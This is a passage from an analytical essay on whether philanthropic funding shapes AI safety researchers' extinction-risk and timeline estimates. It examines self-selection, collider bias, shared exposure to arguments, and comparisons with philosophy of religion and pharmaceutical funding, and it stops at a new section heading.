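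Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the funder's beliefs were too relaxed. In a long essay in December 2021, he rejected Cotra's method and said that comparisons with biology had a poor record of predicting when AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied that he found the report more useful for putting rough bounds on the date than for naming a particular year. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median estimate earlier, to about 2040. Alexander Berger later conceded that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress better than he had.

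The risk estimates in Bensinger's sheet give the charge mixed support. All four Open Philanthropy employees gave lower estimates than all five MIRI employees, but the Open Philanthropy median was still above the whole sample's median of 30 percent.

The dispute weakens the claim that grantees gave short timelines in those years to please Open Philanthropy. If the funder expected AI later than the researchers did, those who wanted to please it had reason to lengthen their timelines. The staff who chose the AI grants may still have favoured applicants who felt more urgency than the organisation's leaders did. Yudkowsky's attack also shows that funding didn't prevent criticism, since Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $14.6 million by then. But an organisation with a famous founder can risk offending a donor more easily than a researcher on a one-year grant can.

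Grantees' incentive to hide short timelines may now have reversed, because the funder's chief executive has expressed regret about having doubted such timelines.

### People whom AI companies pay

Some AI company staff give high risk estimates even though such estimates can hurt their employers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

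*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, but saying that it doesn't know how to control its future product is unlikely to help sell shares. Hubinger does have another financial incentive, which is to defend a safety team's budget.

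In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies, and had published 12 of them by the autumn. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

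These interviews can't be used to estimate what company staff believe on average. SMARTmania reports that Palisade acknowledges its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety team members are overrepresented. Nanda also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. If others feel the same way, worried people stay on safety teams only as long as they think they can help.

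The interviews do show that an AI company employee can give an estimate in the same range as the Summit attendees'. But in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her. Her advice applies equally to grantees, though bias towards an employer and bias towards a philanthropic funder could push estimates in opposite directions.

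Companies may also keep the most worried employees quiet. Mowshowitz wrote that such interviews tend to feature former staff because current staff face cultural pressure not to talk and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. Palisade's published interviews partly fit this because the only person from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. But recruiting interviewees through contacts could produce the same pattern by accident. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks also backed Coxon publicly while working at Anthropic.

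Private messages give some support to the idea that employees had been holding back. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report in The Straits Times based on talks with a dozen employees, quotes someone at Anthropic who wrote of Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying." Employees who speak to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the report can't show how common this view is. If staff hide their concern, a survey that used them as the unfunded group would overstate the gap between them and grantees.

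Paul Christiano's estimates are harder to classify by employer, because he has worked for OpenAI and the US government and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives his views as a private citizen. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his timeline as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress. Both figures are conditional, and neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

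### Prominent researchers outside the network

Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios. Many safety researchers who depend on philanthropic funding give similar estimates. Pressure from funders can hardly explain Hinton's, because he made his career at universities and Google and was famous long before philanthropists began funding AI safety research on a large scale. But he has read and discussed the same arguments as those researchers, and they may have persuaded him too.

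Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, whom Axios also cites, fit the category less well. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at 25 percent. Neither needs a grant, but both run AI companies, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the network, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Even a long list of independent people with high estimates would show only that people can reach such estimates without a grant. Journalists quote Hinton because a Nobel laureate who fears the technology he helped develop is newsworthy, and a laureate who put the risk at 0.1 percent would attract less attention. A better test would be to ask every living winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, the same question and record which of them had ever taken money from the network.

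## Self-selection into the field and selection by the funder

Everyone who answers a survey of AI safety researchers has chosen to work on AI safety, and funders have chosen to support many of them. Either choice can leave grantees with higher risk estimates than other researchers, even if funding has never changed anyone's estimate.

### A gap that money did not cause

Imagine 10,000 machine learning researchers. 1,000 of them put the risk at 30 percent, the other 9,000 put it at 5 percent, and none of them ever changes her estimate. Suppose that 5 percent of the worried researchers move into AI safety, compared with 0.5 percent of the rest. The field then has 50 worried members and 45 less worried ones. Its average estimate is

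(50 × 30% + 45 × 5%) / 95 = 18.2%

The researchers who stayed outside average

(950 × 30% + 8,955 × 5%) / 9,905 = 7.4%

The gap is almost 11 points before anyone has received a grant. The medians are even further apart, at 30 and 5 percent, because just over half of the field is worried. These differences arise even though 95 percent of worried researchers never joined the field.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how strong self-selection would have to be in reality. In the December 2024 ESPAI, 26 percent of respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more, which is odds of 0.35. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, at least half of those who shared their answers put it that high, which is odds of at least 1. The second figure is about three times the first, so a researcher with a high estimate would need to be only three or four times as likely to attend the Summit as a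 colleague with a lower one, whereas the imaginary example assumed a ratio of ten. Self-selection of quite ordinary strength could therefore produce the whole difference, although the ratio is approximate because the two surveys asked different questions at different times.

### When the funder chooses too

Now suppose that all 95 members of the imaginary field apply to a funder with 38 grants to give. The table shows what happens if the funder picks by lottery, if worried applicants are about twice as likely to succeed as the others, and if they are about five times as likely:

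| How the funder chooses | Worried grantees | Other grantees | Average, funded | Average, unfunded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 20 | 18 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 points |
| Worried applicants twice as likely to succeed | 26 | 12 | 22.1% | 15.5% | 6.6 points |
| Worried applicants five times as likely to succeed | 32 | 6 | 26.1% | 12.9% | 13.2 points |

The same 95 people hold the same views in every row, so the funding effect is always zero. The funder could produce the last two rows by preferring proposals that take catastrophe seriously. In the last row, grantees also average almost 19 points more than researchers outside the field, because the two stages of selection add up.

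### What funders ask of applicants

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It encouraged applications from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and initially asked for only 300 words. Many of its favourite topics are experiments on existing models, such as finding inputs that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent. Researchers could do this work well even if they put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent.

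Other parts of the call favour people who share the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its motivations, chiefly the fear that AI systems will develop goals their makers never intended. It also set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. That bar applies to both alarming and reassuring arguments, but a sceptic would most naturally use conceptual work to argue that the danger is overstated. The funder also acknowledged that its list of topics was biased toward areas its evaluators knew.

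Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it ran an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes for arguments that might change its thinking about AI timelines and risk. One winner put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, below 1 percent by default. Another argued that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. So the funder doesn't reward only agreement. But a prize is a single payment, and a sceptic who wants to make a career of this research needs continuing funding.

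### Why people enter AI safety

Many of the field's leading figures seem to have held their views on AI before they took jobs in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join. They presumably read him before they received any grants. Persuasion and self-selection both played a part in these cases, since the arguments changed the researchers' minds and their new views then drew them into the field.

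*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, shows how selection into the field also affects research about it. The interviewer looked for diverse opinions but acknowledged that everyone he approached was already at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. The interviewees still disagreed more than he had expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it, so people evidently don't need to hold one particular view of the danger to enter the field. However, nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample lacked some of the people likely to give the highest risk estimates.

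Selection can also affect timeline estimates, because people who expect powerful AI soon have less patience for slow institutions. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel that "We can't be standing around writing." They might leave a university for a nonprofit that publishes quickly, and most such nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI. Researchers at these nonprofits would then have shorter timelines than professors even if donors had no influence on their estimates.

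People's reasons for entering the field may be changing. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to being recruited to a religion, but she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Some of the newcomers probably want an interesting job in a growing field, and they may be less worried about AI risk than the people who joined when it was unfashionable. This would weaken self-selection. But the growth in applications also gives the programmes more power to select. A programme that accepts nearly everyone can't favour any type of applicant much, and MATS now accepts almost as small a share as Harvard.

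All of this evidence is indirect, because no career survey appears to have recorded people's risk estimates and then tracked which of them entered AI safety.

### People who leave

Selection continues after people have joined. Suppose 100 grantees all start with a risk estimate of 20 percent. After three years, 30 of them have risen to 30 percent, 30 have fallen to 10 percent and 40 haven't moved, so the average is still 20. But people who have come to think the danger is small lose much of their reason to stay, and 20 of those 30 take other jobs. The average among the remaining 80 is

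(30 × 30% + 40 × 20% + 10 × 10%) / 80 = 22.5%

An analyst who surveyed the grantees at the start and again after three years would see their average rise by 2.5 points and might wrongly attribute the rise to the funding. She would avoid this mistake by also surveying the 20 who left.

Researchers leaving the field could also lower its average risk estimate. Very worried researchers may decide that papers are useless and become campaigners, or may lose hope and quit. Nobody has counted these departures, so their overall effect is unknown. A funder can also shift the average in either direction by refusing to renew some grants, since a researcher who loses her salary often has to leave whether or not her views have changed.

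### Comparing only people inside the field

Limiting the comparison to safety researchers, funded and unfunded, can create a link between funding and belief that doesn't exist among researchers as a whole.

Take the same 10,000 researchers and suppose that a funder offers 100 of them a grant to work on AI safety, chosen entirely by lottery. Ten of the 100 are worried and 90 are not, as in the whole population, and all of them accept. Another 50 people join without a grant. They give up better jobs to do so, and 40 of them are worried. The funded members of the field average 7.5 percent:

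(10 × 30% + 90 × 5%) / 100 = 7.5%

The unfunded members average 25 percent:

(40 × 30% + 10 × 5%) / 50 = 25%

Funding appears to have made researchers much less worried, even though the funder chose recipients at random and nobody changed their mind. This pattern arises because people can enter the field either out of worry or because of a grant. Researchers without a grant probably came because they were worried, while those with one may have come for the grant. Statisticians call this collider bias. It occurs when an analyst compares two factors only within a selected group, and both factors made people more likely to be in that group.

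The same bias can hide a real effect. If the grants in this example had raised every recipient's estimate by 17.5 points, the funded members would also have averaged 25 percent, and a survey of the field would have found no gap.

The two kinds of selection bias the comparison in opposite directions. A funder that prefers worried applicants makes grantees look more worried than their unfunded colleagues, while people who join the field without funding make grantees look less worried. A small gap within the field could therefore mean that funding has little effect or that large effects cancel out. An analyst could distinguish these possibilities with data on what people believed before they entered the field, or on applicants the funder rejected.

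### Philosophers who study religion

Philosophers have argued over a similar puzzle. Most philosophers are atheists, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God. Theists may be more likely to choose the subject, or studying it may turn people into theists.

*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) brings together three surveys that allow the comparison. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first, the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. De Cruz ran the second with Johan De Smedt and published the third in *Religious disagreement*.

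| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Philosophers of religion surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers Survey, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 47 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt | 73.1% | 23.9% | 271 |
| *Religious disagreement* | 60.5% | 15% | 119 |

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey had similar results. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a convert to theism, reports that 69.5 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism, while about 67 percent of all respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism. If selection alone produced these gaps, theists would have to be roughly 9 to 20 times as likely as other philosophers to choose philosophy of religion. Explaining the Summit attendees' answers would require far weaker selection.

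To find out whether philosophers of religion held their beliefs before they entered the field, De Cruz asked 139 of them why they had chosen it and whether their beliefs had changed. Among their reasons, 43.9 percent mentioned a religious upbringing or identity, and only 7.2 percent mentioned wanting to defend or spread their views. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. These changes left the group with four fewer believers, so conversion can't explain why 61 percent were theists, and most of the theists must have believed before they entered the field.

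The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list and blogs, and they had to remember their own motives. De Cruz suspects that they understated the influence of upbringing, because philosophers like to think that arguments guide them. Her survey also missed anyone who had lost their faith and then left the field.

Employers may have contributed to the theist majority too. About 30 percent of the respondents worked at faith-based institutions, some of which may prefer to hire believers. But even if all of these roughly 42 people were theists, so were 43 of the remaining 97, or 44 percent. That is well above the share among other philosophers in any of the three surveys, so most of the gap probably arose before anyone was hired.

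Selection may also have shaped the comparison group. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers tend to avoid it and the profession becomes more secular with each generation. Similarly, people who fear AI may be reluctant to build it and so avoid machine learning, which would make general researchers more optimistic as a group.

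### Whether selection tracks knowledge

Safety researchers' higher estimates might also be better informed, regardless of how the researchers came to the field. The blog post *Quick Links* (exapologist, 2012) describes a similar debate among philosophers over whether non-experts should defer to the theist majority among specialists. The main objection to deferring was that self-selection and biased evaluation of the arguments explained the majority.

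De Cruz at first explained her own data in a similar way. In an early survey, she asked philosophers to rate arguments about God's existence, and she thought the results mainly reflected confirmation bias, the tendency to favour arguments for what one already believes. First Things' *arguments for believers* (2012) quotes her later view, reached after analysing each argument more closely, that specialising in the subject also made a difference. Training can therefore affect how people judge arguments even in a field with very strong self-selection, though the effect could come from real insight or from a habit learned from teachers.

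De Cruz also argues that self-selection alone gives a specialist little reason to abandon her view. Someone who became a philosopher of religion because she grew up Christian hasn't learned from this that Christianity is false. Likewise, a safety researcher who entered the field because she was worried about AI hasn't learned that her worry is unfounded. But if 50 researchers already agreed before they joined the field, an outsider who treats the field's average as evidence can learn little from their agreement except that people with this view tend to join.

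Several observations would help separate the effects of knowledge from those of selection. Records of researchers' estimates from before they entered the field would limit how much of their current views could be attributed to what they learned there. The direction of later changes would also be informative. If the evidence supports high estimates, people who enter as sceptics should raise theirs as they learn more, and people who enter worried should not lower theirs as much. De Cruz found movement in both directions among philosophers of religion, which suggests that learning the arguments in that field doesn't shift everyone's views in the same direction. Forecasts could also be checked against events, at least for timelines.

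The most informative people to study are those who enter the field for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The rush of applicants to MATS probably includes many such people, and so does the group that Open Philanthropy described as having barely thought about the subject. Suppose their average estimate is 5 percent when they start and 15 percent two years later, while similar applicants who took other jobs stay at 5. Self-selection couldn't explain the rise, provided that the later average also included those who had left the field. The newcomers might have learned something that outsiders don't know, but they would also have spent two years among colleagues who all make the same arguments.

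## Shared exposure to the same arguments

AI safety researchers tend to read the same essays, take the same courses and attend the same events. If the arguments they encounter there raise their risk estimates, grantees will be more worried than other researchers even if none of them adjusts an answer to please a funder. Whether this persuasion counts as part of the funding effect depends on whether researchers encountered the arguments before or after they were funded.

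### Confound or channel

A diagram of the possible causes needs only three items: arguments, funding and the estimate. Arrows can link them in these ways:

- Confound: arguments → funding, and arguments → estimate
- Channel: funding → arguments → estimate
- Pressure: funding → stated estimate

Exposure to arguments about AI risk is a confounder when it comes before funding. A student might read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI that surpasses humans, become worried and apply for a grant. The book led to both her grant and her estimate, and the grant didn't change her views. When funding comes first, it can change people's estimates by exposing them to the arguments. For example, a programmer accepts a training stipend because he wants a new job, and the programme gives him the same book. He wouldn't have read it otherwise, so any rise in his estimate is an effect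 of funding, even though the new estimate is sincere.

Suppose that everyone starts with a risk estimate of 5 percent, that reading the arguments adds 10 points, and that pressure adds 2 points to every grantee's stated estimate. Of the grantees, 60 percent read the arguments before they received any money and another 30 percent read them because of the grant. Only 20 percent of unfunded researchers have read them. Grantees then average 5 + 0.9 × 10 + 2, or 16 percent, and unfunded researchers average 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 7 percent. The gap of nine points has three sources:

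| Source | Points | Part of the funding effect? |
|---|---|---|
| More grantees had read the arguments before funding | 4 | No |
| Some grantees read them because of the grant | 3 | Yes |
| Pressure | 2 | Yes |

If an analyst compares only people with the same exposure today, the gap between funded and unfunded researchers is two points. Among readers, the funded average 17 percent and the unfunded 15, while among non-readers the averages are 7 and 5 percent. This comparison removes the effect of persuasion and leaves the effect of pressure. Matching grantees to unfunded people who had read the same things before the grant gives a gap of five points, which is the whole effect of funding. Surveys therefore need to cover what respondents had read before their first grant as well as what they have read since.

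In real data, unfunded people who read the arguments in their spare time were probably worried already, while some grantees read them because it was their job. Matching on current exposure would then compare ordinary grantees with unusually worried outsiders and hide some of the effect of pressure, which is another case of collider bias. The remaining two points could also reflect influences other than pressure, such as what grantees learned from their own experiments.

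### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to measuring AI experts' exposure to arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers, which makes Field's description of the link as strong hard to justify.

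The headline figure that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence is also misleading. In the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 percent presumably knew a little about it.

A handful of safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Their published average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were seven of them. A correlation is the average product of two scores, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. These researchers scored about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on agreement that the risks are overstated. The last part of the survey was reached by 87 people. If the seven also scored 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on familiarity, they would have contributed 7/87 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 0.14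 of the 0.23, in a sample of that size.

Most of these safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the study. Their reading, training and choice of career were closely linked, so the survey can't be used to tell whether the arguments influenced both their career choice and their estimates, or whether their careers exposed them to arguments that then influenced their estimates. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. In the much larger ESPAI, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

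Field also ran a small experiment, in which chance, not interest, decided who read what. Respondents received one of four short texts:

- a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other dangerous technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

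Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that people have settled worldviews and defend them. That may be so, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it, so a persuasive argument could easily have failed to show an effect.

### An hour of argument

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, measured a clearer change at a public event in March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience questioned him for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

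Their mean risk estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. 29 people raised their answers, six lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but respondents had picked from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so this is a move of one step on the scale. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
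|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The well-read attendees had probably heard most of the arguments before the event. They weren't already too worried to become more so, since familiarity had no significant correlation with the estimates people gave beforehand. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that the event reassured experts.

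Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may also have felt pressure to sound more worried after his talk. Even so, an average rise of 12 points among near-newcomers is large enough to matter for a study of funding. A grant that pays a newcomer to study the subject could raise her estimate a good deal through argument alone, while a grant to someone who has read about it for years probably wouldn't.

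AI Impacts has also looked at which arguments people find persuasive. In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, along with polls on which were the most compelling. The next month they described presenting an argument to 500 people, in what they called a "casual little survey". Polls like these can help identify the arguments that researchers should ask about in a funding study. But people can find an argument compelling without changing their estimate, and people who choose to vote in a poll on AI risk are probably already interested in it.

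### Months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exercise with 22 people, recruited because they disagreed strongly about AI. It reported that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of roughly 200. Both groups encountered a great deal of new information and opposing arguments, but neither changed its views dramatically.

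The institute had tried something similar on a larger scale the year before. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and debate among 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute rewarded participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one aim was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. A machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki reports that their views converged very little and that experts were still far more worried about AI than superforecasters were.

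A better understanding of AI progress doesn't explain the superforecasters' resistance. The same summary reports that they had given AI only a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the disagreement was also about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), based on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They may have accepted much of the argument but not that it applied to this century.

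These participants were very different from those in the Harvard study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The institute picked the 22 people in its debate because they disagreed strongly, so they were likely to be stubborn, and the tournament needed people willing to argue about catastrophes for months. In the Harvard study, the attendees who had heard least about the subject beforehand changed their views most. Arguments seem to have most effect on people who are new to them and little on those who have already made up their minds. Most general machine learning researchers are probably closer to the Harvard newcomers in how much they know about the subject, though they didn't choose to attend a talk about it.

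### A community's shared ways of forming beliefs

Grantees may spend years among people who repeat an argument, test it and build careers on it. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University describe an "AI safety epistemic community", whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace how it sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) restates their account and lists overlapping funding networks among the things that hold the community together.

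A growing number of people enter AI safety without links to effective altruism or similar movements. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, argues that they still have to pass through institutions shaped by those movements' ideas. A newcomer may get career advice from 80,000 Hours, discuss her work on a forum where extinction is a standard topic, and enter a contest whose sponsors chose the problem. Ahmed asks whether the result could be an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. On this account, exposure to the same arguments both confounds comparisons of funded and unfunded researchers and is a channel through which funding can affect their estimates, because the same institutions prepare people for funding and surround them once they have it.

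The team listed the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were paying for, and then described what they had in common. This is a sensible way to map a funded community, but it misses anyone who does similar work without that money, so it can't show whether unfunded safety researchers have different habits or beliefs.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) respond to the wider claim that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the field works largely on practical problems. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images. But their search ended in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the websites where much of the community that Ahmed describes holds its discussions. Their review and Ahmed's account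 therefore cover different people, and both can be right.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* showed that there is dissent inside the community too. One commenter on *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety*, a forum post that called the field a monoculture, had started safety work before reading *Superintelligence*, even though they knew of MIRI and disliked its approach.

The two pictures of the field create a practical problem for a funding study. To hold exposure constant, an analyst needs some grantees who barely know the arguments and some unfunded researchers who know them well. If she recruits through the community's forums and training programmes, nearly everyone will know them. If she recruits researchers whose papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, many will have no network money, but few may have considered extinction. Transformer describes young researchers who train, find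 funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". The more accurate that description is, the fewer useful comparisons the analyst can make.

### When the arguments reach unfunded researchers

Funders also pay for reports, courses and events that can move the estimates of people who never receive a grant. Leaving selection aside,

*observed gap = funders' total influence on grantees − their influence on the comparison group*

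Suppose the network's publications have raised everyone's risk estimate by six points and a grant adds another three. The funders have then raised grantees' estimates by nine points, but the gap between funded and unfunded researchers is only three. That gap correctly measures what a grant does to one person, but it understates how far the funders have shaped opinion.

The Harvard event is a small example of this spillover. Soares runs an organisation that received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and he raised the estimates of an audience that probably included few grantees. Prize competitions may reach more researchers. Ahmed and her colleagues noticed that these competitions were increasingly held at academic computer science conferences, with prize pools of up to $1 million.

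Field's survey suggests that some ideas have spread further than the terms for them. Although 63 percent of respondents barely recognised the phrase "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who agreed may have picked up the idea indirectly from safety researchers, but they could also have got it from films or worked it out for themselves.

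The ESPAI results limit how much spillover is plausible. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in the 2016 and 2023 rounds, while the network grew from a small group of funders into the field's main source of philanthropic money. If spillover had a large effect on the profession, the median should have risen, unless something else was pushing estimates down. A small effect might not have changed the median.

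Warnings can also make people more sceptical. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared such extrapolation to naive stock-market forecasts. If the network's output has this effect on outsiders, it widens the gap between their estimates and those of grantees, and the comparison would overstate the funders' influence on their grantees.

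### How much weight agreement deserves

When 100 researchers who learned from different sources agree, their agreement is strong evidence. If they all relied on the same few essays, a mistake in those essays could have misled all of them. A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. Treat each person's answer as the truth plus an error, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. If all the errors have the same variance σ², the average of n answers has a variance of

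σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent answers has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3. Adding people barely helps once r is more than slightly above zero:

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
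|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A group's effective size can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between its members' errors, no matter how large the group is. If r were 0.3, the 59 Summit attendees would count as about three independent opinions. The formula also applies to general machine learning researchers, since they share textbooks, conferences and news. If r were only 0.1 for them, the 1,580 respondents to the latest ESPAI would count as about ten. Both values of r are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them.

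The formula concerns errors, and people can agree without sharing an error. Astronomers, for example, all give nearly the same distance to the Moon because they have good measurements. Researchers can't work out r from the spread of answers in a single survey, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together. They could estimate r for timelines by checking many forecasts against events and seeing whether people missed in the same direction, but this won't work for extinction.

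Independent checks would help stop shared errors from spreading. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The papers also covered technical methods, not the probability of catastrophe. But if even claims that others could test in a laboratory rarely get an outside check, arguments about the distant effects of AI are unlikely to be checked more often. Navaie proposes a code of research practice with eight principles, including independent verification.

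Shared views also make the gap between funded and unfunded researchers harder to measure. Colleagues influence each other and employers hire people who fit in, so grantees at one organisation give similar answers, as the MIRI answers in 2021 were. The same formula then applies within each organisation, with r as the correlation between colleagues' answers. If r is 0.3 and a survey covers 100 grantees, 20 from each of five organisations, the sample is equivalent to 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 15 independent respondents. With four grantees from each of 25 organisations, it would be equivalent to about 53.

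## How other fields have tested whether money shapes expert opinion

In medicine, energy policy and economics, researchers have compared what experts conclude with who pays them. They usually find that experts lean towards the payer. But funding was not randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so self-selection or funder selection could explain at least part of every difference they found. The most useful studies test for a pattern that pressure from funders would produce but selection wouldn't.

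### Doctors in a dispute over heart drugs

In March 1995 Bruce Psaty told a meeting of the American Heart Association that patients on calcium-channel blockers, a newer and more expensive treatment for high blood pressure, had a higher risk of heart attack than patients on older drugs. Doctors then argued in medical journals about whether the drugs were safe. *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) classified articles from this debate as supportive, neutral or critical and surveyed their authors about financial ties to drug companies. Among supportive authors, 96 percent had ties to a maker of the drugs, compared with 60 percent of neutral authors and 37 percent of critical authors.

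These figures give the share of authors with ties in each camp, but a study of funding should compare the views of people with and without ties. An odds ratio allows this comparison because it is the same in both directions. The odds of having a tie were 0.96 / 0.04, or 24, among supporters and 0.37 / 0.63, or 0.59, among critics. The ratio of the two is about 40, so if we leave out the neutral authors, the odds of supporting the drugs were about 40 times as high for authors with ties as for those without.

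The difference is very large, but the ties and opinions were measured at the same time, and a company looking for speakers or advisers would naturally approach doctors who already liked its product. Supportive authors were also more likely to have a tie to any drug company, whatever it made, so part of the pattern may reflect a general difference between doctors who work with industry and those who don't. More than a third of the critics had ties to a maker of the drugs they were criticising, so taking the money evidently didn't determine what a doctor wrote.

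### Drug trials and their conclusions

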